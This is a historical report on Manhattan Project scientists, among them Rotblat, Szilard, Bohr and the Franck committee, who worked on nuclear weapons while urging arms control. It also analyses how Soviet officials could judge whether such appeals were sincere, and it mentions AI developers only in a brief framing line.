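# Scientists who built nuclear weapons while urging arms control, and the comparison with AI developers

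## Who the bomb scientists were and how a rival could read their appeals

The physicists who designed the first nuclear weapons were also among the first to ask for limits on them. From 1944 onward some of them pressed for international control, which in the 1940s meant placing atomic energy under a world body with powers of inspection or ownership. Later they pressed for arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons, their testing or their deployment. Several did so while still designing weapons or advising those who did. In this report, the dual position means working on a dangerous technology while urging limits on it. Any worthwhile limit needed Soviet consent, so success depended heavily on how Soviet leaders saw the people asking for it. Some AI developers now hold a similar position toward the systems they train, and the bomb scientists are the obvious comparison.

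### The project and its employers

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British help. It began out of fear of Germany, where scientists had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that a fission chain reaction could make a bomb. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, Szilard wrote a warning in August 1939 for Albert Einstein to sign and send to President Roosevelt, who formed a uranium committee that autumn. After the United States entered the war, the Army Corps of Engineers took on the work under General Leslie Groves.

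Most of the work took place at three large sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium by raising the share of the rare isotope uranium-235. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in reactors. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago was smaller but matters more here than its size suggests. Its experimental reactor produced a self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Manhattan Project*.

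Most of the senior scientists were civilians employed by a university or a company under Army contract. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, and DuPont built and ran Hanford. Groves first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists as commissioned officers, but two physicists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, thought a military setting would be bad for research. Groves and the science administrator James Conant then promised in writing to keep the laboratory civilian through 1943, and according to the Atomic Archive's *Oppenheimer and Groves*, the planned militarisation never happened. Oppenheimer directed the laboratory's research while the Army handled its security.

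It also controlled the flow of information. Groves compartmentalized the work, so most workers knew only what their own task required and could discuss it only with designated supervisors. At Los Alamos, people with white badges could attend Oppenheimer's lectures on the whole project's progress; construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue. Censors read all the mail in and out, and nobody travelled between sites without Groves's permission. Congressional leaders had agreed to secret budgets with no legislative oversight, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) recounts. A worried scientist therefore could not write to a newspaper, a senator or a colleague abroad, but he could talk to people with the same clearance, or send a paper up the chain of command and hope that the officials whose policy he questioned would pass it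 on.

These rules loosened after the war but did not end. The Smyth Report, the official account the government released on 12 August 1945, also showed project scientists the boundaries of "safe" speech, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, power over "restricted data", which the historian Alex Wellerstein describes as a new and sweeping category.

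### The German bomb that never came

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, shows how fear of Germany led scientists to work on the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, Rotblat recalled the "mental torture" of deciding in 1939 whether to do so. His old professor in Poland looked over his rough calculations and found nothing wrong with them, but said that he himself would not do the work. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat settled on deterrence as his rationale, reasoning that an Allied bomb would keep Hitler from using a German one.

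That reason no longer applied by the time the work was finished. In October 1944 James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. (Sherwin was surprised that the date was so early, since direct evidence came later, from an Allied mission to Europe, but Rotblat stood by it.) Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first nuclear test, in New Mexico on 16 July. The target was now Japan, and the officials planning the bomb's use were already thinking about its effect on the Soviet Union. The Army Air Forces bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, killing more than 200,000 people by the end of the year.

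### Four courses open to a troubled scientist

Rotblat left the project after doubts that began in March 1944, when Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house in Los Alamos, where Rotblat was lodging. In *Rotblat Account*, four decades later, Rotblat recalled Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of soldiers a day against the common enemy. In the interview with Sherwin, the remark is milder, and subduing the Russians is "one purpose" of the project. The difference matters if the remark is used as evidence of American policy, and Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words. Conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about a coming arms race added to his unease, and the October intelligence settled it. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 and turned to medical physics. In *Retrospective*, an obituary of Rotblat,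 John Holdren calls him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

Rotblat gathered several reasons from talks with colleagues for why other scientists did not leave the project as he did. The most common was curiosity. People wanted to see whether the calculations would come true, and put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He judged that all these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that most of the rest were content to let others decide how the bomb would be used. This was one man's impression, and he could hardly test it at the time, because security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons once he announced that he was leaving.

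Szilard stayed at the Met Lab, where he was chief physicist, and dissented from inside. The lab had already produced the Franck Report, a memorandum against surprise use of the bomb, when he gathered 69 co-signers for a petition to President Truman in July 1945. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) wrote that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed, and asked the President not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The signers accepted that circumstances might still force its use. They also argued that the American lead carried an "obligation of restraint", and that breaking it would weaken the country's position when it later sought control of the weapon. One of Szilard's best arguments came from the secrecy rules. In a covering letter to colleagues at other sites, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4,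 1945*, Szilard (1945) pointed out that the public did not know a choice existed, so those who had worked on atomic power "alone are in a position to form an opinion".

Oppenheimer sat with Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton on the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up in May 1945 to consider atomic policy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes the panel's conclusion: "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." In the same advice, the panel made an early proposal for diplomacy over the bomb, recommending that the government tell Russia, France and China about it before using it and invite suggestions on how to cooperate. The government accepted the advice on military use but not the advice on diplomacy, and Truman gave the Soviets only a hint about the weapon at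 Potsdam in July.

Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, came to represent the fourth course, building and campaigning at once. For decades after the war, he worked on weapons and argued in public for limits on them. Oppenheimer's influence depended on officials asking for his opinion, but Bethe could also address the public, as far as classification allowed, with current knowledge of the weapons.

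In practice, these categories overlap. Szilard was at least nominally working on the project while he collected signatures against using the bomb, and Oppenheimer advised on the bomb while he was building it. Only leaving the project, as Rotblat did, rules out holding both roles at once.

### Five readings of one appeal

When an American weapons scientist calls for restraint, a Soviet official may take him for a sincere messenger who believes what he says and knows what his government might accept. The scientist hopes for this reading, but research on go-betweens suggests why it is hard to get. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016), a review of work on diplomatic communication, reports an argument by the political scientist Andrew Kydd that a mediator who wants only to prevent conflict has a reason to distort the truth to prevent it, so neither side should trust his account of the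 other. A physicist whose greatest fear is nuclear war has the same problem. But Kydd also found, in the physicist's favour, that an unbiased go-between does better than a partisan one when the problem is mutual doubt that the other side wants peace, rather than a dispute over goods. The nuclear rivalry involved both mutual doubt and disputes over goods.

A more suspicious official will think the scientist is speaking for the government. Strict secrecy makes this more likely, since an outsider may reasonably assume that someone who knows such secrets speaks only with permission. Groves later gave some support to this suspicion when he said that the Interim Committee existed less for its advice than to show Americans and "the leaders of other nations" that the War Department had not decided alone to use the bomb.

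An intelligence service may see the same scientist mainly as a source of secrets. His sincerity about restraint matters little to it, except as a sign that he might be willing to talk. American security officers made this inference about their own scientists. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier alleging that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, and the officer conceded this. Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard while the petition was still circulating, and wrote to Churchill's science adviser for help on 4 July 1945, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Fear of spying was reasonable in general, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Rotblat's own British team, was passing bomb information to the Soviets, though he made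 no appeals for restraint.

The official may also read the appeal as a sign of division among the Americans. Trager summarises a finding by Kenneth Schultz that foreigners learn more from a government that faces an open opposition, because the opposition will expose a bluff. The parallel is loose, since scientists are not a party seeking office, but their dissent could similarly suggest that the Americans are less united behind the weapon than they sound. That can help a negotiation, but it can equally persuade the official's government to offer nothing and wait for American politics to limit the weapon.

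A rival may also decide that the speaker has no influence. In Szilard's case this would have been about right. Neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw his petition before Hiroshima, according to the introduction to the *Szilard Petition* at the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Army files contain two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and the researcher Gene Dannen thinks officials drew them up for retaliation. If officials in Washington aren't listening to a scientist, a rival can learn little from him about what they will do, however honest he is.

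Several of these readings can be true at once, and different people in the same government may believe different ones. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests affect which signs of an adversary's intentions an observer finds credible, and that leaders and their intelligence agencies are therefore likely to differ.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

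All five readings face the same difficulty, which is that words are easy to produce. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a distinction that still organises the subject, between signals, which are statements or acts that a government can manipulate to create an impression, and indices, which are facts about it, such as its population or resources, that it cannot readily manipulate. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, a profile of his colleague, describes indices as too costly or too integral to an actor's make-up to fake, and treats the pair as the forerunner of what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The later terms are stricter. A signal is costly only if the sender gives something up by sending it, whatever happens next. Otherwise it is cheap talk, even if the listener's reaction ends up hurting the sender.

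An appeal for arms control can be weak evidence that the speaker is sincere. For example, a Soviet analyst might think that, of every 100 American scientists who might speak up, 30 are sincere and 70 would speak only to lull Moscow. Calling for arms control is easy and makes a scientist look good, so the analyst might expect 90 per cent of the sincere scientists and 80 per cent of the insincere ones to do it. That makes 27 sincere speakers and 56 insincere ones. Hearing an appeal would therefore raise the analyst's estimate of the chance that the speaker is sincere only from 30 per cent to about 33 per cent (27 in 83).

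Suppose the scientist does something harder, such as publicly giving up his career, and that half of sincere scientists would go that far but only 5 per cent of insincere ones. The same arithmetic now gives a chance of 15 in 18.5, or 81 per cent, that he is sincere. The analyst's estimate rises because the ratio between the two rates is ten to one instead of nine to eight. A sacrifice helps the analyst only so far as it widens that ratio. If a government could secretly compensate a man it had told to resign, his resignation would be much weaker evidence. Even an analyst who was certain that the scientist was sincere would not know whether the scientist's government agreed with him.

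Trager describes models in which cheap talk can convey information because the speaker wants to be believed next time. He notes that practising diplomats have often seen a reputation for honesty as belonging to individuals rather than states, so a scientist who says the same thing for thirty years might be believed. The models also allow a "babbling" equilibrium, in which nobody attends to the signals and so nobody has a reason to make them accurate.

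A rival also could not judge a government's intentions by ignoring the talk and watching the factories. The Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report* recounts that the committee generally favoured international agreements with inspection, and wanted the United States to go on producing as much fissionable material as possible if no agreement came. A government would keep its reactors running whether it was hedging in good faith or had no intention of agreeing to anything. A rival would have the same trouble judging a scientist who builds weapons while campaigning for arms control, since his laboratory work is consistent with both sincere and insincere appeals.

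Resigning might have shown a rival that a scientist's appeals were sincere, but Rotblat, the only one who resigned, had to keep his reasons secret. Security officers insisted on this, and he and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without learning why he was leaving.

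## Niels Bohr's proposals for openness, 1944 to 1950

Niels Bohr's warning of a coming arms race had unsettled Rotblat. Bohr took the same warning to Roosevelt and Churchill while he was still advising the people who were building the bomb. He proposed a policy of openness, under which states would give one another full access to information about their scientific, industrial and military work. He wanted the Western allies to raise the idea with the Soviet Union before they used the bomb, and preferably before they had finished it.

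### A consultant with a second errand

Early in 1943 Bohr turned down a secret invitation to Britain because he did not believe that anyone could build an atomic bomb before the war ended, according to Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (2006). That autumn he fled occupied Denmark along with thousands of other Danes of Jewish descent, accepted a second invitation, and learned in London how wrong he had been. He then went to the United States as a member of the British team. His son Aage, also a physicist, came as his assistant, and the two worked in Los Alamos, Washington and London under the names Nicholas and James Baker, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Aage Niels Bohr*.

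Bohr gave occasional technical help. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, credits him with settling a dispute over the neutron initiator, which starts the chain reaction, for the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. Oppenheimer thought Bohr mattered more for morale, and recalled in a 1964 essay in The New York Review of Books that he "made the enterprise seem hopeful, when many were not free of misgiving". Bohr's hopes for a peaceful outcome therefore helped keep troubled physicists at work on the weapon. He held this early version of the dual position, working on the bomb while urging arms control, until he left the United States in June 1945, a few weeks before the first test.

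### Why Stalin should hear first

Bohr made his case in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944 and extended it in another dated 24 March 1945. He quoted both at length in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

Bohr argued that the project, though huge, had taken less effort than anyone might have expected, and that each advance was making the explosive materials easier to produce and their effects stronger. Physicists everywhere had grasped the basic principles before the war, so other industrial countries would catch up. Without an agreement on control, he warned, the Americans and British might gain only a temporary lead while creating "a perpetual menace to human security". In a letter to Roosevelt of 7 September 1944, which a Soviet physics journal reprinted in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), he added that Germany's expertise would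 presumably soon be available to all the victors.

Bohr thought secrecy would make the nuclear arms race worse. Several countries had already explored atomic weapons in secret for fear of being left behind, and he expected the wartime allies to have serious disagreements once they had beaten Germany. He did not think the usual diplomatic measures could control a competition that each side was preparing for in secret.

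Bohr also wrote that governments could assure themselves of one another's sincerity only once they were discussing what each would concede. An insincere government would be less willing to make a real concession. While the bomb was unfinished, he argued, the Americans and British could raise the question "in a spirit of friendly advice". If they waited until the competition was well advanced, the same proposal would look like an attempt at coercion, "in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce".

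In his March 1945 memorandum, Bohr called for universal access to scientific information and for international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones. He thought inspection could work because producing the explosive materials takes a large and distinctive industrial effort, which inspectors could find if they had the right to look. A standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organisation, would follow new developments and recommend changes to the controls. On its advice, the organisation would decide when countries could safely use atomic energy in industry.

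In the first conversation, the Americans and British would only have had to ask how each partner would respond if the possibilities that physicists already knew in outline turned out to be real, without handing over a bomb design. Bohr also suggested that scientists who had known one another before the war could make the first, non-committal contacts.

An obvious objection is that Bohr's proposals required far more of the Soviet Union than of the United States. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr understood that an open world would be out of character for the Soviet government, but hoped that an early offer of cooperation in science and industry might change that character. Oppenheimer knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope" of such a change. He still thought the attempt would have done Americans good by curing them of their delusions about how well secrecy worked.

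### Churchill, Roosevelt and the Hyde Park agreement

Early in 1944 Bohr explained his ideas to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt. Frankfurter spoke to the President and came back with an encouraging message for Bohr to take to London. In London, Bohr found a letter from the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza inviting him to work in Moscow. Kapitza had worked in Cambridge until 1934, when the authorities stopped him from leaving the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British Secret Service agreed that the letter might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project, and they wrote a friendly refusal together, as Aaserud recounts.

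Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Henry Dale, the President of the Royal Society, had worried that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would be too much for a preoccupied Prime Minister. Churchill spent much of the meeting bickering with Lord Cherwell, his science adviser, and Bohr could hardly speak. Six days later Bohr wrote to Churchill. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944) praises the joint project at length and reports that Roosevelt saw in it "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities". It touches on competition and control in a few tactful sentences and does not mention the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer knew of no reply from Churchill.

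Roosevelt was much warmer. He talked with Bohr at length on 26 August and promised to take the matter up with Churchill. Bohr then sent the letter of 7 September, again suggesting that scientists' personal connections might help convey what was at stake. Oppenheimer thought this follow-up "may have had unhappy consequences".

The two leaders met later that month at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a short aide-mémoire, or record of agreement, whose text is in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion that they tell the world about the project with a view to international control. They agreed that they might use a bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and that their governments would keep collaborating after the war. They also ordered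 enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill went further in a letter to Cherwell, writing that Bohr "ought to be confined" or at least made to see that he was close to "mortal crimes".

Oppenheimer pointed out that Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected something Bohr never proposed. Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin, with a public explanation only after the governments had reached some understanding. But a clearer account probably would not have won Churchill over, because he wanted Bohr watched for leaks to the Russians, and Bohr's plan began with telling Stalin about the bomb.

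Bohr's friendships with Soviet physicists were part of what he had to offer, but they also brought him under suspicion. Aaserud traces the suspicion mainly to his contact with Kapitza, and less to his conversations with Frankfurter, who had no clearance. The people responsible for the bomb's secrets were less worried. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, reported in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret parts of the project. Bush was far more alarmed that the President was settling post-war atomic policy with the British without his normal advisers. Roosevelt's agreement with the British was so closely held that American officials had no authenticated copy after he died. Churchill enclosed a photograph of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, and the State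 Department's editors later printed the text without the clause on Bohr.

Friends cleared Bohr's name, but he did not regain access to President Roosevelt and never got to see Stimson, the Secretary of War. Oppenheimer did not know whether Roosevelt read the March 1945 memorandum before dying that April.

Meanwhile, Soviet spies were already reporting on the bomb project. The writer Thomas Powers, in a 1994 exchange in The New York Review of Books, dates the first reports from inside the American project to about July 1943, more than a year before Hyde Park. Soviet knowledge was still incomplete, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, apparently had not heard of Los Alamos as late as December 1944. Even so, telling Stalin privately in 1944 would have revealed less than Roosevelt and Churchill supposed. Soviet officials who read the reports could see that their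 allies were hiding the project from them, which was the kind of distrust Bohr had warned about.

### Twenty-two questions in Copenhagen

Bohr returned to Denmark in August 1945, and Soviet officers visited him that November. Lavrenty Beria, who ran both the secret police and the Soviet atomic project, explained the visit to Stalin in *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (1945). He described Bohr as progressive-minded and as "a staunch supporter of the international exchange of scientific achievements". He wrote that this "gave us grounds" to send a group to get information about the bomb from Bohr. The Russian wording, which Wellerstein reproduces, ties the decision specifically to Bohr's support for exchange.

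According to a summer 1994 report by the Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group that atomic scientists founded, the physicist on the mission learned just before the interview that Soviet intelligence also considered Bohr a British agent.

That physicist was Yakov Terletsky of Moscow University, who knew little about nuclear physics. Alexei Kojevnikov, a historian who interviewed him in the 1990s, described the preparations in a 1994 report of the Federation of American Scientists. Terletsky first heard of the plan on 20 October. Four leading Soviet atomic physicists gave him a 90-minute lecture and a list of questions to learn by heart. He travelled with an intelligence colonel and an interpreter, and carried a letter of introduction from Kapitza. Wellerstein thinks Beria chose a novice so that Bohr could not work out from the questions how much the Soviets already knew.

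Terletsky met Bohr at Bohr's institute on 14 and 16 November and asked him 22 questions. *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945) records his answers, which Terletsky and the interpreter wrote down from memory at the Soviet embassy. Bohr told them that the Americans separated uranium-235 both by gaseous diffusion and electromagnetically, and that their reactors used graphite to slow the neutrons and water for cooling. Wellerstein compared the most interesting answers with the Smyth Report, public since August, and found almost nothing new. When asked how many neutrons each fission releases, Bohr said more than two but declined to give an exact figure. The Smyth Report had put the number between one and three, and anyone could infer that a working bomb needed a number towards the upper end. Bohr's least guarded remarks were hearsay, such as a rumour that the Americans removed plutonium from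 the reactors once a week, and they seem unlikely to have helped anyone build a bomb.

Several answers were misleading, probably deliberately. Bohr said that he did not know what the bombs dropped on Japan were made of, which Wellerstein regards as a lie. He also said that he had never seen a production installation. Wellerstein is unsure about that claim, but Bohr had described the "gigantic production machinery" in his letter to Churchill as an unforgettable sight for anyone allowed to see it. He dismissed a "super-bomb" made of some new substance as unreal, although Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr knew of the thermonuclear idea during the war and alluded to it in his letters to Roosevelt and Churchill. The last question seems to have been whether the bomb compressed its explosive material. Bohr said that there was no need for this, although he had helped choose a part for a bomb that worked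 that way.

Bohr spoke most freely when Terletsky asked about defence against atomic bombs. He said the only defence was international control and the exchange of scientific discoveries. He added that all the scientists who had worked on the bomb, "without exception", were indignant that it had become the property of a group of politicians. This was a large exaggeration, and a Soviet reader could easily have taken it as evidence of a split between American scientists and their government.

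Bohr's message may also have changed on the way to Moscow. Terletsky later recalled Bohr's main idea as 'every country should have the bomb, beginning with Russia, because its spread would guarantee peace'. In the written answers, Bohr instead calls for international control, as he did in everything he wrote. The Federation's report takes Terletsky's version seriously and notes other signs that Bohr saw some benefit in the spread of nuclear weapons. Still, an official who wanted the Soviet Union to have the bomb had an obvious reason to remember the conversation that way.

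### Did the interview help the Soviet bomb?

*Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, a journal article, presents the interview with Bohr as the operation that acquired "the missing information for the creation of the bomb". Its main evidence is Kurchatov's evaluation, which is too short and vague to support that claim. In *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning* (1945), Kurchatov wrote that Bohr had given definite answers about the main directions of the work. He said the answer on uranium separation had satisfied the colleague who asked for it, and he recommended that three theorists study a remark about how effectively the bomb uses uranium. He also listed questions about physical data and constants, but reported no useful answers to them.

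Wellerstein suspects that Kurchatov made the note as positive as he could to keep Beria happy. He also guesses that the remark about uranium came from Bohr's muddled answer on compression. If so, the one point Kurchatov singled out for further study was among the least reliable things Bohr said. The Soviet project probably gained no more than the confirmation about uranium separation, which had some value to people who suspected that the Smyth Report was disinformation.

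In his 1994 memoir *Special Tasks*, Pavel Sudoplatov, the intelligence officer who oversaw Terletsky's mission, placed the meeting in 1946 and claimed that Bohr had looked at a drawing of a Soviet reactor that would not start and pointed to the fault. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB West Was Used to Build Bomb* reports that the director of the Russian State Archives thought the interview record supported Sudoplatov's account. But the record contains no mention of a drawing or a faulty reactor. Kojevnikov points out that the Soviets did not even finish the building for the reactor until June 1946, seven months after Terletsky's visit. Terletsky considered the mission a failure, and Aage Bohr, who was in the room, insisted that his father gave away no technical secrets, as Time's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow* reports. The Soviets had far better sources by then. On his first working day in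 the intelligence department, Terletsky had found some ten thousand pages of secret reports, most of them American.

Bohr may have been less careful in public. On 3 October 1945 he lectured to Danish engineers, and a newspaper announced that he had revealed the secret of the bomb. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's article, citing Bohr's collected works, says the newspaper quoted Bohr as giving a daily output of three kilograms of uranium-235. The commenter believes this went beyond the Smyth Report. Groves sent a man to tell Bohr to keep to what was in that report. Kojevnikov suggests the lecture may have prompted the Soviet mission.

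Bohr appears to have reported the Soviet approach to Western authorities. Powers states that he told Danish and British intelligence officers before he invited Terletsky to the institute, that agents monitored the meeting, and that a second son listened from the next room. This fits how he had handled Kapitza's letter in 1944. It also fits his behaviour that September, when British officials warned him of a rumoured Soviet plan to kidnap him. He replied that his knowledge was incomplete and promised to take no foolish risks, according to Physics World's *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr*. So the Soviets were wrong to believe he was a British agent, but he was keeping British intelligence informed.

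### The Open Letter and its Soviet readers

After the war Bohr kept trying to persuade American officials in private. He was unhappy with the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American plan of 1946 for international control, because it did not put openness at the centre. In 1948 he took a new memorandum to George Marshall, the Secretary of State. He hoped Marshall would tell the United Nations that America was ready to do away with secrets, but Marshall did not do so.

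Bohr made his proposals public in an Open Letter on 9 June 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the American decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that he had consulted no government and had had no connection with any secret atomic project since returning to Denmark. His 1944 plan had depended on Soviet cooperation, but he now argued that an American offer of mutual openness would improve matters whatever the immediate response. A government that refused, he wrote, would be confessing "lack of confidence in the strength of their own cause". Soviet leaders could easily have seen such an offer as a trap, though the argument might well have appealed to American officials.

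Bohr acknowledged that opening up would demand greater changes from countries building new societies "in temporary seclusion", by which he clearly meant the Soviet Union and its allies, and he asked others to help them. But he refused to join the Soviet-backed Stockholm appeal of the same year, which called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, because he thought any approach had to begin with a full exchange of information.

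The letter did not appear in Russian until October 1985, thirty-five years later, in a Soviet physics journal. Suvorov (1985), in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, praised Bohr's "well founded alarm" about the fate of humanity and his boldness towards the Western "monopolists of atomic weapons", but rejected his proposal. He argued that openness was incompatible with capitalism because capitalist firms depend on industrial secrets even when they make peacetime goods. In his view, something like an open world was possible only among socialist countries and was a naive dream elsewhere. He passed over Bohr's point about secluded societies, although the Soviet Union was then among the most secretive states. He quoted Bohr's line about lack of confidence and answered that the Soviet people were sure of their cause and needed only peace.

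There is little sign that leaving weapons work made Bohr more credible in Moscow. He had already left when Beria sent officers to question him, and they were interested in what he had learned from that work. Leaving was also weak evidence of sincerity. The war was over, the bomb existed and Bohr had his own institute to return to in Copenhagen, so an insincere consultant would have gone home too. Suvorov mentioned that Bohr left America before the test, but he suggested that Bohr had sensed the Western leaders' distrust of him, and he drew no conclusion about Bohr's sincerity. He admired Bohr for having stood up to those leaders and been rebuffed. Suvorov's commentary was written long afterwards and for publication, so it is poor evidence of what Stalin's officials thought in 1950. It does show that a Soviet writer could accept Bohr as sincere and still find his proposal unacceptable.

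## The Franck Report and the Chicago scientists, 1945

Bohr took his warning to Roosevelt and Churchill on his own. A year later, a committee of seven scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago sent a similar warning to Washington in a secret memorandum dated 11 June 1945. It became known as the Franck Report, after the committee's chairman, James Franck, a refugee from Germany who had won the 1925 Nobel Prize in physics. The other members were the physicists Donald Hughes, Joyce Stearns and Leo Szilard, the chemists Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, and James Nickson, a medical doctor in the biology division. Rabinowitch wrote the text and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

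### Why Chicago had time to argue

In early 1945 Los Alamos was racing to finish the bombs, but the Met Lab had already done most of what the Army wanted from it, and its reactor designs were in use at Hanford. Byers (2002) connects the slower pace in Chicago with the growing talk there about the post-war world.

Some of that talk went through official channels. In November 1944 a committee under Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, gave the Met Lab's director, Arthur Compton, a long prospectus on what its members called "nucleonics", meaning nuclear science and all its uses. They hoped for international regulation of atomic weapons and generous government funding of nuclear research in peacetime. Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, argues that historians have concentrated on the hopes for arms control and neglected the plans for the field. He also suspects that the Chicago archives make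 the laboratory's dissent look too much like a matter of individual conscience. Met Lab scientists gave the university personal papers that mixed professional documents with private opinions, and archivists put most work into the collections that researchers already used. His warning is useful for reading the Franck Report, because the Franck committee tied part of its case for restraint to continued support for its members' own field.

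On 31 May, the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, discussed Ernest Lawrence's suggestion that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the others rejected it because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a demonstration might waste the shock of a new weapon. The Interim Committee recommended bombing, without warning, a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Compton told the Met Lab's scientists about these conclusions on 2 June. His briefing prompted the report, and Franck's committee met within days.

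Some of the committee's members were also unhappy about who was advising the government. On the day they finished the report, Franck, Rabinowitch, Stearns and Szilard joined other colleagues in writing to Stimson to ask him to add the chemist Harold Urey to the Scientific Panel. The letter is in Szilard's file at the UC San Diego Library.

### No lasting secret and no safe lead

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote as citizens who knew of a danger that almost nobody else had heard of, and claimed no authority on politics. They argued that science had often provided a defence against the weapons it created but could promise none against nuclear weapons, so protection would have to come from political arrangements. They then considered the reasons an official might give for thinking that the United States could manage without an international agreement.

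Like Bohr, they thought secrecy could not preserve the American lead for long. The British knew almost as much as the Americans, the French would catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the main facts by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. Once peace came, project scientists would scatter to universities and continue closely related work.

The United States and its allies could not monopolize uranium either. They controlled the largest known deposits, but not the old mines in Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union was already mining radium, which comes from uranium ore, and its territory covered a fifth of the world's land. The committee thought it far too risky to base national security on the hope that such a large country had little uranium.

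American industry could build more and better bombs than any other country's if it kept producing them at full capacity in peacetime, but the committee did not think this would make the country safe either. A bigger American stockpile could make an attack more likely, because a rival who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first, especially if he suspected the Americans of planning to attack him. He could hide bombs in the major American cities and set them all off together.

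Without an agreement, the only protection the committee could suggest was to scatter the country's industry and the populations of its big cities. The members estimated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles, so the country would have to spread out until no area that size was worth attacking. They admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, and said they raised it to show what the alternative to an agreement would involve.

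The Franck Report predicted that the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. The forecast was good, but it is weaker evidence for the committee's reasoning than it looks, because the committee expected rivals to rely on published physics and their own skill, and the Soviet project also had thousands of pages of stolen reports. Soviet physicists were also working on a bomb before the first demonstration, so the race had already begun.

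Officials broadly shared the dissenters' forecast that the American monopoly would be short, but the two groups disagreed about what to do while it lasted. After hearing from the project's industrial contractors, the Interim Committee estimated the American lead over the Soviet Union in production facilities at three to ten years.

### Using the bomb and then asking for trust

The committee believed that every major power, including the Soviet Union, would dread nuclear attack, so only a lack of mutual trust could prevent an agreement. It offered no evidence about Soviet policy to support this belief, though much of its argument depends on it. If the committee was right, the way the United States first revealed the bomb would matter a great deal. A country that had secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and suddenly used it would find it very hard to convince others that it wanted such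 weapons abolished.

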